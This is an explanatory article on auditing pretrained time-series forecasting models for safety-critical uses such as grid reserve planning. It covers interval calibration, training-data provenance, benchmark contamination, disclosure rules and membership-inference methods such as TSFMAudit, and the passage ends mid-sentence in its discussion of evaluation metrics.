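# Auditing the training data and behaviour of pretrained models before safety-critical use

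## What an auditor needs to establish about a pretrained model

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains once on broad data and that other people reuse for many tasks. The original training, called pretraining, sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for any input. The pretraining corpus is all the data the developer uses at that stage. The best-known foundation models are the language models behind chatbots, and most of their users had no part in the training and have never seen the corpus.

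Since 2023 researchers have applied the same idea to forecasting. A time-series foundation model (TSFM) learns from a large collection of time series, which are measurements in time order such as hourly electricity demand or weekly shop sales. It can then forecast a new series with no change to its weights. The user supplies the series' recent history and the model continues it, which forecasters call zero-shot forecasting. The term has a narrower meaning here than it does for language models. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* that a language model can handle new kinds of problem, whereas a TSFM handles new series, subject areas and forecast lengths, but the problem is still forecasting.

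Pretrained models are attractive mostly for practical reasons. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) argues that they change how organisations produce forecasts, since one pretrained model can replace a separate model for every series, but that no across-the-board gain in accuracy has been demonstrated. If a bad output at a power grid, hospital or aircraft maker can injure someone or cut off supply, an auditor (a regulator, an outside assessor or the organisation's own safety staff) needs evidence about the model, even though somebody else made it.

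### From past values to a forecast with intervals

*Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan, Joosen and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of time series foundation models (TSFMs) that the French company Mistral released in October 2026. The paper measures how long the models take to forecast 96 future steps from 2,048 past values, for example tomorrow's electricity demand at 15-minute steps from about three weeks of readings.

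The model first rescales each series by its own mean and spread, so that megawatt readings and shop sales have a common range. It then cuts the rescaled history into patches of 32 consecutive values and turns each patch into a vector. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, relates the patches to one another and to the empty positions that stand for the future. The model can also take in other series alongside the main one, which forecasters call covariates. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon model that accepts temperature forecasts and holiday calendars as covariates.

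For every future step Timestral produces 21 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99, and converts them back to megawatts. The 0.95 quantile is the level that demand should stay below 95 times in 100, so the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles together bound a 90% prediction interval. The model learns to place them through a training penalty called the pinball loss. For quantile level $\tau$, outcome $y$ and predicted quantile $\hat q_\tau$, it is

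$$\rho_\tau = \max\big(\tau (y-\hat q_\tau),\ (\tau-1)(y-\hat q_\tau)\big).$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, the loss is 95 when the outcome is 100 MW above the predicted quantile and 5 when it is 100 MW below. Training therefore raises the predicted quantile until outcomes exceed it only about one time in twenty.

That rate holds for data like the training data, so it depends on the corpus. Petralia and colleagues treat the corpus as a prior, a set of assumptions about which processes could have produced the history the model is given. Too much unpredictable variation in the corpus makes the intervals wide even for regular series, and too little makes the model overconfident. Two models with the same design could produce different intervals for the same three weeks of demand because their developers collected different data.

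### A grid operator and its reserves

A hypothetical grid operator is considering an open-weight TSFM, one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer discloses the training data. The operator's daily routine is standard. It forecasts load (total electricity demand) for every hour of the next day, schedules power stations to meet that forecast, and pays for reserve, which is extra capacity on standby in case the forecast is wrong.

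Suppose the model's median load forecast for 6 p.m. is 30,000 MW and its 0.95 quantile is 31,500 MW. Leaving wind and solar aside, the operator schedules 30,000 MW and holds 1,500 MW of upward reserve. If load reaches 32,400 MW, 900 MW remain uncovered. The operator then has to find faster corrective measures, the grid's frequency can drop, and in a severe case the operator may have to disconnect customers, known as load shedding (Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez, 2026, *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift*). Over-forecasts can also cause problems, such as wasted wind and solar output, but these are usually milder.

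Costs determine which quantile the operator should use. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) applies a standard result from inventory theory. Let a unit of reserve cost $c_R$, let a unit of shortfall cost $c_S$, and let $D$ be the largest excess of load over forecast in the period that the reserve covers. One more unit of reserve costs $c_R$ for certain and saves $c_S$ only if $D$ exceeds the reserve $R$. It pays to keep adding until

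$$P(D > R) = c_R / c_S,$$

so the best reserve is the $(1 - c_R/c_S)$ quantile of $D$. If shortfall costs twenty times as much as reserve, that is the 0.95 quantile. Real markets work on similar lines. California's grid operator buys a product called imbalance reserves hour by hour, as CAISO's *Recreating Mosaic Requirement for Imbalance Reserves With Data Available in OASIS* (2025) explains, and an early account of the design from ESIG (2024), an association of grid engineers, put the requirements at the 2.5 and 97.5 percentiles of forecast error. The market's own monitor, CAISO DMM (2026), has since supported a lower level. Whatever the level, a forecast can fail the operator through its upper quantile even when its median is good.

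During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, forecast a load of about 127,000 MW for 23 December 2022 and saw about 136,000 MW, according to the American Public Power Association. The forecast was too low by nearly 7% of actual load. *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by staff of FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability, puts the usual target at around 3% or less. It found that most of the operators at the centre of the storm significantly underestimated their peaks. Several operators in the southeast disconnected customers, cutting more than 5,400 MW of load in total. PJM did not have to. Unexpected generation outages, which peaked at 90,500 MW, were a bigger problem than the forecasts. An under-forecast tends to do damage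 by using up spare capacity that is then needed for another problem, such as these outages.

The operator might consider a TSFM because TSFMs have performed well in forecasting benchmarks. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) compared four TSFMs with four models trained from scratch on three load datasets. Chronos-2, one of the TSFMs, performed best when future covariates were available or well forecast. Its lead shrank as those forecasts got noisier, and under severe noise TimesNet, one of the models trained from scratch, was more robust. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026), which covers energy forecasting more broadly, also found that zero-shot TSFMs with covariates performed best in aggregate.

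Some of the evidence is unfavourable. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) reports zero-shot errors from 7.7% to over 14% across solar, wind and load, and concludes that they are far too high for grid operations. The trade publication RTO Insider reported that PJM's error on hourly peak loads in November 2025 was 1.17%. The figures are not directly comparable, since single solar sites are much harder to forecast than a whole region's load, but PJM's is closer to what a replacement would have to match.

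### Two measures of a forecast

Forecasters often report accuracy as the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It divides the model's mean absolute error by the error that a crude rule, the seasonal naive forecast, made on the history before the forecast began. The crude rule repeats the value from one season earlier, for instance the same hour yesterday. With $T$ past values, season length $m$ and $H$ forecast steps,

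$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

Suppose forecasting each hour with the previous day's value for that hour was off by 1,200 MW on average over the past year, and the model's forecasts for four hours tomorrow are off by 300, 500, 700 and 900 MW. The model's mean absolute error is 600 MW, so its MASE is 600/1,200 = 0.5.

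Published figures do not all use this denominator. *Zeus* (2026), which introduces another TSFM, defines MASE as the model's error divided by the seasonal naive error, without specifying the period over which the naive error is measured. If tomorrow brings a cold snap and the seasonal naive forecast misses by 2,400 MW, dividing by tomorrow's naive error gives the same forecast a MASE of 0.25. The largest Timestral model's headline score of 0.6575 on GIFT-Eval, a public forecasting benchmark, is the average across 97 test configurations of the model's score divided by the seasonal naive forecast's score. An auditor should not compare it with a raw MASE from the operator's own data.

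MASE also ignores the direction of errors, so a model that is always 600 MW too low scores the same as one that is always 600 MW too high. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) therefore proposes measuring the extra capacity that would cover 99.5% of under-forecasts. It also proposes a check for bias, because a model could otherwise look safe by forecasting too high.

Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the model's stated intervals. It doesn't show how many misses fall above the interval and how many below. Suppose the operator checks 90% intervals over 200 hours and load falls inside in 172 of them. Coverage is 86%, with 28 misses where 20 would be expected. If 26 of the 28 were above the interval, load exceeded the 0.95 quantile in 13% of hours instead of 5%, and a reserve set at that quantile would have run short more than twice as often as planned.

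Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues note that coverage reflects the number of misses but not their size, so they pair it with the average number of megawatts left uncovered once the reserve runs out. They also stress that a quantile's label does not guarantee how often outcomes will exceed it in service, particularly as weather, demand and the mix of power stations change. Ansari and colleagues report that Chronos-2 had the best calibration in 23 of 24 comparisons on three benchmarks. That is a good reason to shortlist the model, but it does not show how well the intervals would perform on this operator's coldest evenings.

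### Why reuse breaks the usual safety argument

Safety assurance for a trained component usually assumes that the applicant chose and controlled the training data. Such an applicant can argue that the data covers the operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system has to work. The applicant can also hold out some data before training and use it only for testing. If a test exposes a fault, the applicant can look for bad records in the training data, remove them and train again.

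With a TSFM, another company has already made those choices, with no particular use in mind. The grid operator cannot tell whether the training data included winter peaks like its own. It can set last winter's load aside as a test, but if it publishes its load data, the developer may already have trained on it. Meyer and colleagues traced one dataset of Australian electricity demand through the literature and found that the developers of Lag-Llama and Timer had pretrained on it, while those of Chronos and TimesFM had used it as an unseen test. A dataset can therefore be a fair test of some models but not others, and the operator needs the developer's records to know which. Those records often have gaps. For example, Petralia and colleagues state that the last stage of Timestral's training mixed real and synthetic series, but they name none of the real datasets. If the operator finds a problem,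 it can adjust the model, correct its output or choose a different one, but it cannot rebuild the model without the bad data.

### Four claims that people run together

When someone calls a pretrained model "verified", they could mean any of four things:

- a data claim, that the corpus contained certain datasets and did not contain others
- a training claim, that a declared procedure, with no undeclared steps, produced the weights
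- an identity claim, that the model now in service is the one the auditor examined
- a behaviour claim, that errors and coverage stay within stated limits under stated conditions

Each can be true while the other three are false or unknown.

A developer might publish a complete and accurate list of its training corpus, so its claim about the data holds. But an engineer may have edited the weights after training to raise a benchmark score, and the release notes may omit this. The hosting company may also serve a compressed copy to save money, and nobody may have tested the model on winter load.

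*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system that records fingerprints of the weights and of each batch of data at every training step, and replays a random sample of the steps to catch cheating. This lets a verifier check that the declared procedure produced the final weights, even if the developer keeps its data private. The check does not establish whether a customer's supplier is running those weights, and a developer can follow the declared procedure and still produce a poor forecaster.

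The European Open Source AI Index records that the language model Mistral Large 3 has downloadable weights, but no training code or information about its pretraining data. A hospital could download the weights file, compute its cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if any part of the file changes) and confirm that it runs exactly the file it examined. This would establish the model's identity, but the hospital would still have no account of the data or training to check, and would not yet have tested the model.

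Most buyers care about the behaviour claim, which can hold even when nothing is known about the model's data or training. Suppose the grid operator subscribes to a forecasting service and logs a year in which the 90% intervals contained the actual value in 90% of hours. The supplier discloses neither data nor training procedure, and in July it replaced the model without notice. The year's record is accurate, but it averages the results of two models, so it does not establish the coverage of the one now in use.

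The claims are separate, but the evidence for one often depends on another. A good score on old data supports the behaviour claim only if that data was absent from the training corpus, and a test result applies to later use only if the same model is still running. However, an auditor could prove the data, training and identity claims without knowing whether the forecasts are any good.

### What each level of access allows

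How far an auditor can get depends on what the developer hands over.

| Access | Data claim | Training claim | Identity claim | Behaviour claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface only | Statistical inference from outputs | Developer's word | Repeated queries can reveal a change but cannot prove sameness | Testable, for whichever model answers |
| Downloadable weights | Statistical inference with more to work from; a certificate allows exact checks | Testable only with a certificate | Exact match, if the user runs the file itself | Testable and repeatable |
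| Full training records | Searchable corpus, though its completeness needs separate proof | Testable by replaying some or all of the training | Exact match, if the records include the final weights | Testable and repeatable |

Liu and Sharma propose the kind of certificate listed in the table. For an open-weight model, the certificate lets a verifier confirm that particular test records were absent from training. If the training data is open too, the verifier can also confirm that particular records were present. Both checks require the developer to have produced the certificate during training, so a model already on the market without one would need a new training run to get it.

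Downloadable weights help an auditor establish which model is in use only if the operator runs them itself. An operator that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company sees only an interface, so the first row of the table applies.

The grid operator in the example downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, so it can settle the identity claim in minutes and test behaviour for as long as it likes. It has to assess the data claim from the developer's documents and statistical inference, and it has only the developer's statements to support the training claim. Whether it can responsibly let the model set reserves depends on how much testing can compensate for the limited evidence on data and training.

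## What developers' records say about training data

Documented provenance is a developer's written account of where its training data came from and what happened to that data before training. A full account of one electricity dataset would have four parts. The source is the organisation that measured electricity demand and the website or archive that supplied the copy. The licence sets out what the developer may do with the data. The transformation history lists changes made to the data before training, such as converting megawatts to gigawatts, averaging five-minute readings into hourly ones, filling gaps or shortening the series. The exact contents are the values and timestamps used in training.

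The licence doesn't affect whether last winter's load is a fair test, though it may matter to the grid operator's lawyers. The operator can learn from the source that an overlap with the training data is possible. To confirm or rule out an overlap, the operator needs the exact contents of the training data, or a transformation history detailed enough to rebuild them, and many developers publish neither.

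### Datasheets, model cards and bills of materials

A datasheet is a list of questions for a dataset's creators, such as why they made the dataset, what each record represents, how they collected and cleaned the data, and who maintains it. Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, borrowing the idea from the datasheets that come with electronic components. A model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes a trained model in a few pages. It covers intended uses, test results and known limitations, usually with a short description of the training data.

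A bill of materials is an inventory that software can read. The two main standards, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as lists of the packages inside a program and now have fields for models and datasets, including name, version, supplier, licence and cryptographic hash. This is probably the most useful format for an auditor, who can use the hash to check whether a data file from the developer matches the one listed. But a matching hash does not show that the developer trained on the file, and the format cannot reveal a dataset that the developer left out. A digital signature shows who issued the inventory and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show that the contents are true.

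All of these documents are the developer's own statements. They are still useful, because a company that makes a specific false statement takes a legal and commercial risk and may later be caught. But many statements are vague or missing. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open models, which found model cards for only 44.2% of models. Large companies also omit documents or publish them late. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 late enough that British lawmakers asked about it.

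The records for forecasting models are just as uneven. *When, Not How Much* (2026), which tests TSFMs on rare events, sorts each pairing of a model and a test dataset by what the model's documentation discloses: an overlap, an exclusion, or too little to tell. Moirai-1.1 falls into the last group for every dataset because its release documentation does not describe its training data. Chronos-Bolt's model card lists the retail dataset M5 among those not used in training, but the documentation discloses too little to tell whether the other test datasets were used. Sundial's corpus includes in-house collections that its developers do not itemise. The paper also cautions that a disclosed exclusion does not verify that the test series were absent, and this applies even to well-documented models.

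An honest developer can also get its own history wrong. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that people build datasets by trial and error, then document the process as a clean sequence of steps. Orr is mainly concerned with accountability for language models, and wants developers to explain why they made each choice as well as what they included. Those reasons can matter a great deal to a safety auditor. For example, a developer might delete every reading far outside a series' normal range, assuming that faulty meters produced them. That rule could remove the peaks recorded during a winter storm, and "we removed outliers" in a datasheet would not alert the grid operator to the loss.

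### Where 22 forecasting models got their data

Meyer and colleagues show how far these records go when someone reads them all. They took 22 TSFMs published at leading machine learning venues up to January 2026 and worked out which datasets each team had used. For some models, establishing this means reading the paper, its appendix and the source code. They identified 401 datasets and recorded the role that each one played for each model:

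- pretraining, where the team used the dataset only for the initial training, so it cannot serve as a test of that model
- train/test, where the team split the dataset in time, fine-tuned the model on the earlier part and tested it on the later part
- zero-shot, where the team kept the whole dataset out of training and used it only for testing

Some teams pretrained on Australian Electricity Demand, others used it as an unseen test, and the Moirai team split it by time into training and test portions. Each team chose its own combination of datasets, and the field has not agreed to reserve any dataset for testing.

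Only 6% of the 401 datasets, or about 24, had never been in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data, so only those could support a zero-shot comparison of all 22 models. The true number may be lower, because the count relies on what developers disclosed and would miss an undisclosed or renamed copy. A buyer comparing only two or three models would have many more datasets that none of them had trained on. A dataset is excluded from the 6% if even one team trained on it, although every other team may have kept it as a test, so the figure does not mean that 94% of published test results are contaminated.

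Researchers still sometimes test models on data used in pretraining. Meyer and colleagues noticed that the TimesFM team appears to have pretrained its model on an hourly traffic dataset that is also part of the benchmark it reported. They also found a peer-reviewed comparison of TSFMs for electricity load that used a dataset from the pretraining data of every tested model. Another benchmark accidentally included three datasets from the pretraining corpora of some of the models. On those three, the models that had trained on the data beat the best of the others by 47% or more in squared error. On the remaining datasets, the best TSFM led by between 0.3% and 14%. An operator that chose a model based on the three overlapping datasets would have badly overestimated its advantage.

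### The Solar dataset

Some overlaps are hard to see even when every team names its data, because people copy datasets between repositories and change them. Meyer and colleagues trace one case that starts with a US national laboratory's solar power data for every state. The LSTNet repository, a collection of datasets from an earlier forecasting project, contains only the Alabama part, which other collections then redistributed.

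| Collection | Region | Time step | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos pretraining corpus | All US states, direct from the laboratory | 5 minutes, 1 hour | Pretraining for Chronos |
| Monash repository | Alabama | 10 minutes, 1 week | Pretraining for TinyTimeMixers and Lag-Llama |
| GIFT-Eval | Alabama, through LSTNet | 10 minutes, 1 hour, 1 day, 1 week | Public test set |

Chronos may have had an unfair advantage on GIFT-Eval's Solar test. Its training corpus and the test set differ in size, region, time step and immediate source, but both include solar data from Alabama. The corpus has five-minute readings, and averaging two consecutive readings gives a ten-minute value, the time step used in the test set. If the underlying Alabama records are the same, which their common origin suggests, anyone could compute much of the test set from the training data.

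TinyTimeMixers and Lag-Llama came out before GIFT-Eval, so their developers could not have known to avoid the overlap. Sundial's developers tested on GIFT-Eval and state that they removed overlapping data, but they do not list what they removed, so an outsider cannot tell whether it included Solar. The TiRex and Toto teams noticed the overlap and dropped the dataset as a precaution. The TiRex team also noted that it is hard to verify that copies in different repositories are identical.

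### Why matching names or values fails

The simplest check is to search the developer's list for the test dataset's name. This would miss the overlap between Elecdemand, a series in the Monash repository, and Australian Electricity Demand. Elecdemand is part of that dataset under a different name, with every value divided by 1,000, so a search for exact values would also fail.

Take four invented half-hourly readings of 4,000, 4,400, 5,200 and 4,800 MW. The scaled copy reads 4.0, 4.4, 5.2 and 4.8. The two have no number in common, and their files have different hashes. But many TSFMs, including Timestral, first rescale each series by its own mean $\bar x$ and spread $s$:

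$$z_t = \frac{x_t - \bar x}{s}.$$

Dividing every $x_t$ by 1,000 also divides $\bar x$ and $s$ by 1,000, so the factor cancels and both versions become −1.34, −0.45, 1.34 and 0.45. The model receives the same input from the two nominally different series, so training it on one also trains it on the other.

An auditor with access to the corpus could rescale all the series in the same way before comparing them, which would catch Elecdemand but not a copy with a different time step. For example, averaging the four readings into hourly values gives 4,200 and 5,000 MW, neither of which appears in the original. Filling in missing values also makes copies harder to detect. *When, Not How Much* found that the pretraining collection published alongside GIFT-Eval contains all 145,063 series of its web-traffic source over the same dates, and that the two versions differ only in how they store missing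 values.

Dataset names don't reliably identify the data. Meyer and colleagues found one electricity dataset under the names ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014, Electricity and ECL. The Monash and GluonTS collections both have a dataset of car ride shares from 2015 and cite the same origin for it, but one contains Lyft trips and the other Uber trips.

A more thorough search would rescale every series, convert it to a common time step, slide it along the test series and look for near-perfect correlation. A person would still have to judge whether each match is a copy, because two solar plants a few kilometres apart can produce almost the same curve. Even a series that is not a copy can reveal something about the test period, which is indirect leakage. The bigger obstacle is that the search requires the corpus itself, not just a list of dataset names.

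### What language-model developers disclose

Researchers have examined the records of language models for longer. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning and legal researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that on popular hosting sites, licence information was missing for over 70% of datasets and error rates were above 50%. A licence is often a single line of text, which is easier to record than the history of how a dataset was transformed, so there is little reason to expect those histories to be more complete or accurate.

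The best evidence about the developers themselves is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on whether they adequately disclose each of 100 items. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, scored 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. Stricter scoring may explain part of the fall, since only nine of the 100 items carried over unchanged. The scores on individual topics are therefore more informative than the trend.

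Companies averaged 31% on how they acquired their data and 15% on the data's properties, the lowest average of any topic. Eight of the 13 scored zero on properties. They did not adequately disclose the size of their data or its mix of languages and subjects, gave no outside party access to it, and did not describe it well enough for anyone to reproduce it. OpenAI scored 8% on acquisition and Google scored 33%, and both scored zero on properties. Mistral, which later released Timestral, scored zero on both topics for its language model Mistral Medium 3. IBM scored 100% on both.

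No company, including IBM, disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data. For an auditor this is the most worrying result, because only the developer could measure the overlap directly. Full marks on data sources would not make up for this, because those items cover only the five largest sources of each kind, and one utility's load data would be very unlikely to be among them.

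The scores cover language and image models that were flagships in May 2025, many of which developers have since replaced. None of the scores directly measures a TSFM, but the explanation for their spread probably applies to TSFM developers too. Wan and colleagues argue that companies share incentives to keep quiet, but that a range from 0% to 100% under the same market conditions must largely reflect each company's own choice. If so, a buyer with enough purchasing power can reasonably ask for more information than developers have published.

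### What the EU's public summary requires

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form's three sections. The first identifies the developer and the model, and gives the types of data (text, images and so on) with one of three broad size ranges for each. The second lists the data sources. The third describes certain processing steps, chiefly how the developer respected copyright and removed illegal content.

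The amount of detail developers must give depends on the source of the data. They must name large public datasets. For web pages they collected themselves, they must describe their crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content, with a lighter rule for small companies. They need to disclose only limited information about licensed data. They must list other private datasets only if these are already publicly known, and can otherwise describe them in general terms. They must also name the AI models that generated any synthetic data.

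The form does not ask for the exact mix of sources or for individual works. The Commission left these out because the Act requires a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed, and requires the Commission to take trade secrets into account. The form is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will not check whether particular content was in the training data.

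Small developers have managed to comply. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored each against 242 criteria. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, did best, scoring 93% for transparency, while Microsoft's document scored 33%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The researchers found nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Enforcement did not begin until August 2026, and models already on the market when the duty took effect have until August 2027 to comply, so the January count shows only early compliance.

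Even a perfect summary would leave most of the grid operator's questions unanswered. It would reveal an overlap with the operator's load data if that data belonged to a large named dataset, but not if it came from a small website or an unnamed private collection. The collection period shows when a crawler visited a site, but a crawl in 2025 can pick up load readings from 2009. The operator would also want to know how many severe winters the corpus contains and whether the developer resampled or trimmed the series, and the form has no required field for either. Apertus earned its high grade because its developers answered the form's questions well, but those questions are mostly about rights.

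The duty also probably does not cover TSFMs at all. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a TSFM only forecasts, even if it accepts many kinds of series.

### Why developers withhold data, and the replies

Companies object to disclosing their training data most forcefully on grounds of trade secrecy. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* describes how many regard their selection and cleaning of data as the recipe for their models, and fear that competitors could reconstruct it from a detailed disclosure. The concern is reasonable for TSFMs too, because their forecasts depend heavily on the corpus.

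xAI has taken the argument to court. Since January 2026 California has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data in 12 categories, with an exemption for systems whose only purpose is operating aircraft in national airspace. xAI contends that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak, in violation of the US Constitution. A federal judge declined in March to block enforcement. xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that ruling on 18 November, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

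Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) reply in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that the law requires no source code or model weights and amounts to an ingredient label. They seem right that such a summary reveals little, but that also makes it of little help to a safety auditor. As Orr summarises it, OpenAI's disclosure under the law lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, a description that would fit almost any corpus.

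Developers also have a legal motive for staying silent about their training data. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) says that developers used to disclose more, and became secretive to gain a competitive advantage and avoid liability. Demand readings probably attract fewer copyright claims than novels do, but a developer may still have collected them in breach of a website's terms or a supplier's contract.

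Privacy is the strongest reason for withholding some kinds of time series. Household meter readings show when people are at home, and hospital monitoring data belongs to patients. A developer may have no right to publish either, but it could still publish the region, period, time step and processing of each collection. That would answer several of the operator's questions without exposing anyone's readings.

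Most of these objections are to public disclosure, and an auditor doesn't need the data to be public. The developer could let an independent assessor search the corpus under a confidentiality agreement, much as the FDA, the US medical regulator, reviews confidential files from suppliers. The assessor should run the search instead of the developer, because an operator that sends its test data to the developer can't be sure that the next version of the model won't be trained on it. One item in the Transparency Index is whether a third party has direct access to the training data. IBM met it, so such access is possible at least for a large commercial developer.

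Confidential access addresses concerns about trade secrets well and privacy fairly well. It helps less with legal exposure, since a developer that fears a lawsuit may not want an assessor's findings in writing. It also requires the developer to have kept the corpus as it was used in training. If the search finds no trace of last winter's load, the assessor still needs evidence that the model was trained on the files searched and no others.

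## Inferring from a model whether it was trained on a dataset

When a developer will not let anyone search its corpus, an outsider can still look for traces of a dataset in the model's behaviour. Training reduces a model's error on its training data, so the error is usually slightly lower on those records than on comparable records outside the training data. Membership inference uses this difference to estimate whether a particular record was in the training data. Dataset inference does the same for a whole dataset. For the grid operator, a record might be one day's load curve, and the dataset might be all of last winter's load.

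Any such test can miss data that the developer used or flag data that the developer did not use. Sensitivity is the share of training data that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unseen data that it flags. A test that is right 60% of the time may still not classify any single record with confidence. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers should judge these tests by their sensitivity at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and found that most earlier tests did badly by that standard.

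Tests of whether a single record was in the training data have worked poorly on language models. Rossi, Marek and colleagues recount in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) that much of these tests' apparent success came from comparing older training text with newer unseen text, which differs in topic and wording. Once researchers removed that difference, most of the tests did no better than guessing. Dataset inference tries to overcome this problem by combining weak signals from many records. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 52% of the time can't be distinguished from a fair one after ten tosses, but it can after 10,000. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) applies membership inference to forecasting models, both for single records and for all the records belonging to one user.

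### Why an accurate forecast is weak evidence

Forecast accuracy alone cannot reliably show whether a model was trained on a dataset, because some series are easier to forecast than others. Suppose an auditor flags any dataset that the model forecasts unusually well, and tries this on two invented series. The first is a city's demand for street lighting, which the model was not trained on. Demand follows sunset and sunrise, so almost any method can forecast it to within 1%. The second is the output of a single wind farm, which the developer did train the model on, but the model's forecasts are still off by 15%. The auditor would mistakenly flag the street lighting series and clear the wind farm series.

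A time-series foundation model (TSFM) can have very low error on a smooth seasonal series it has never seen. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of several reasons why tests built for language models transfer badly to TSFMs.

Language models have a version of the same problem. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on reworded conversations between real patients and doctors. They then ran a standard membership test, in which a lower score suggests that the data was used in training. The real conversations scored 0.411 on average, while conversations written by ChatGPT, which were not used in the fine-tuning, scored 0.115. The test result pointed to the wrong dataset, probably because synthetic conversations are simpler and easier to predict.

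### How TSFMAudit works

Li and colleagues present what they believe is the first method for detecting contamination in time series foundation models (TSFMs), where the pretraining corpus included a test dataset or a transformed copy of it. They measure how easily the model adapts to a dataset rather than how well it forecasts it. If the model learned the dataset's patterns in pretraining, a short round of further training should reduce its error quickly while barely changing its weights. This idea depends on experimental support, because a model that has already learned those patterns might have little room to improve.

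The auditor fine-tunes the model on the suspect dataset for ten epochs (passes through the data), using 128 past values to forecast the next 24. After each epoch $t$ the auditor records the loss $\ell_t$, which is the mean squared forecast error, and $w_t$, the distance that the weights in the main body of the network have moved from their starting values. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the relative loss drop $d_t$ and the adaptation efficiency $a_t$ are

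$$d_t = \frac{\ell_0 - \ell_t}{\ell_0}, \qquad a_t = \frac{d_t}{w_t}.$$

Suppose the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.40, a relative drop of 0.20. If the weights moved by 0.5, the efficiency is 0.20/0.5 = 0.4. If they moved by 2 for the same drop, it is 0.20/2 = 0.1. The higher efficiency gives more reason to suspect that the model was trained on the dataset.

A model can also adapt quickly because the dataset is easy, so the auditor repeats the procedure with four reference models that have had no pretraining on time series. Two are small neural networks that start from random weights. The third combines classical statistical forecasts, and the fourth, VisionTS, was trained on photographs. For each of the three quantities ($w_t$, $d_t$ and $a_t$), the auditor computes the difference and the ratio between the suspect model's result and each reference model's, which gives 24 numbers per epoch.

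Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of the 24 numbers and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. The weights are learned from datasets already labelled "contaminated" or "clean". The auditor keeps the epoch whose scores agree best with the labels on a validation set, then sets the threshold at the highest score that any clean validation dataset received. Only a higher score counts as contaminated. This strict threshold flags no clean validation dataset, but it will miss many contaminated datasets.

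The auditor must fine-tune the model and compare its weights before and after, which in practice requires an open-weight model. A variant that uses only the losses scored almost as well on average, but it still requires fine-tuning. An operator that pays for forecasts through an interface could use neither method.

### How well it worked

Li and colleagues audited six time series foundation models (TSFMs): Chronos, TiRex, TimesFM 2.0, Kairos and two versions of Moirai. They used 187 datasets, 137 for the main experiment and 50 from a newer benchmark.

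Li and colleagues had no access to the full corpora, so they took their labels from documentation. They labelled a dataset as contaminated for a model only if an official paper, model card or repository stated that the developer had pretrained on it. They labelled everything else "clean", but stress that this means only that they found no documented evidence of use. Some of these labels are probably wrong, given the undeclared and renamed copies that Meyer and colleagues traced. If the audit correctly flagged an undeclared copy, that would count as a false alarm, so the published results may somewhat understate the method's accuracy.

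The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the labels and −1 if every verdict is wrong. With TP and TN for correct "contaminated" and "clean" verdicts, and FP and FN for wrong ones,

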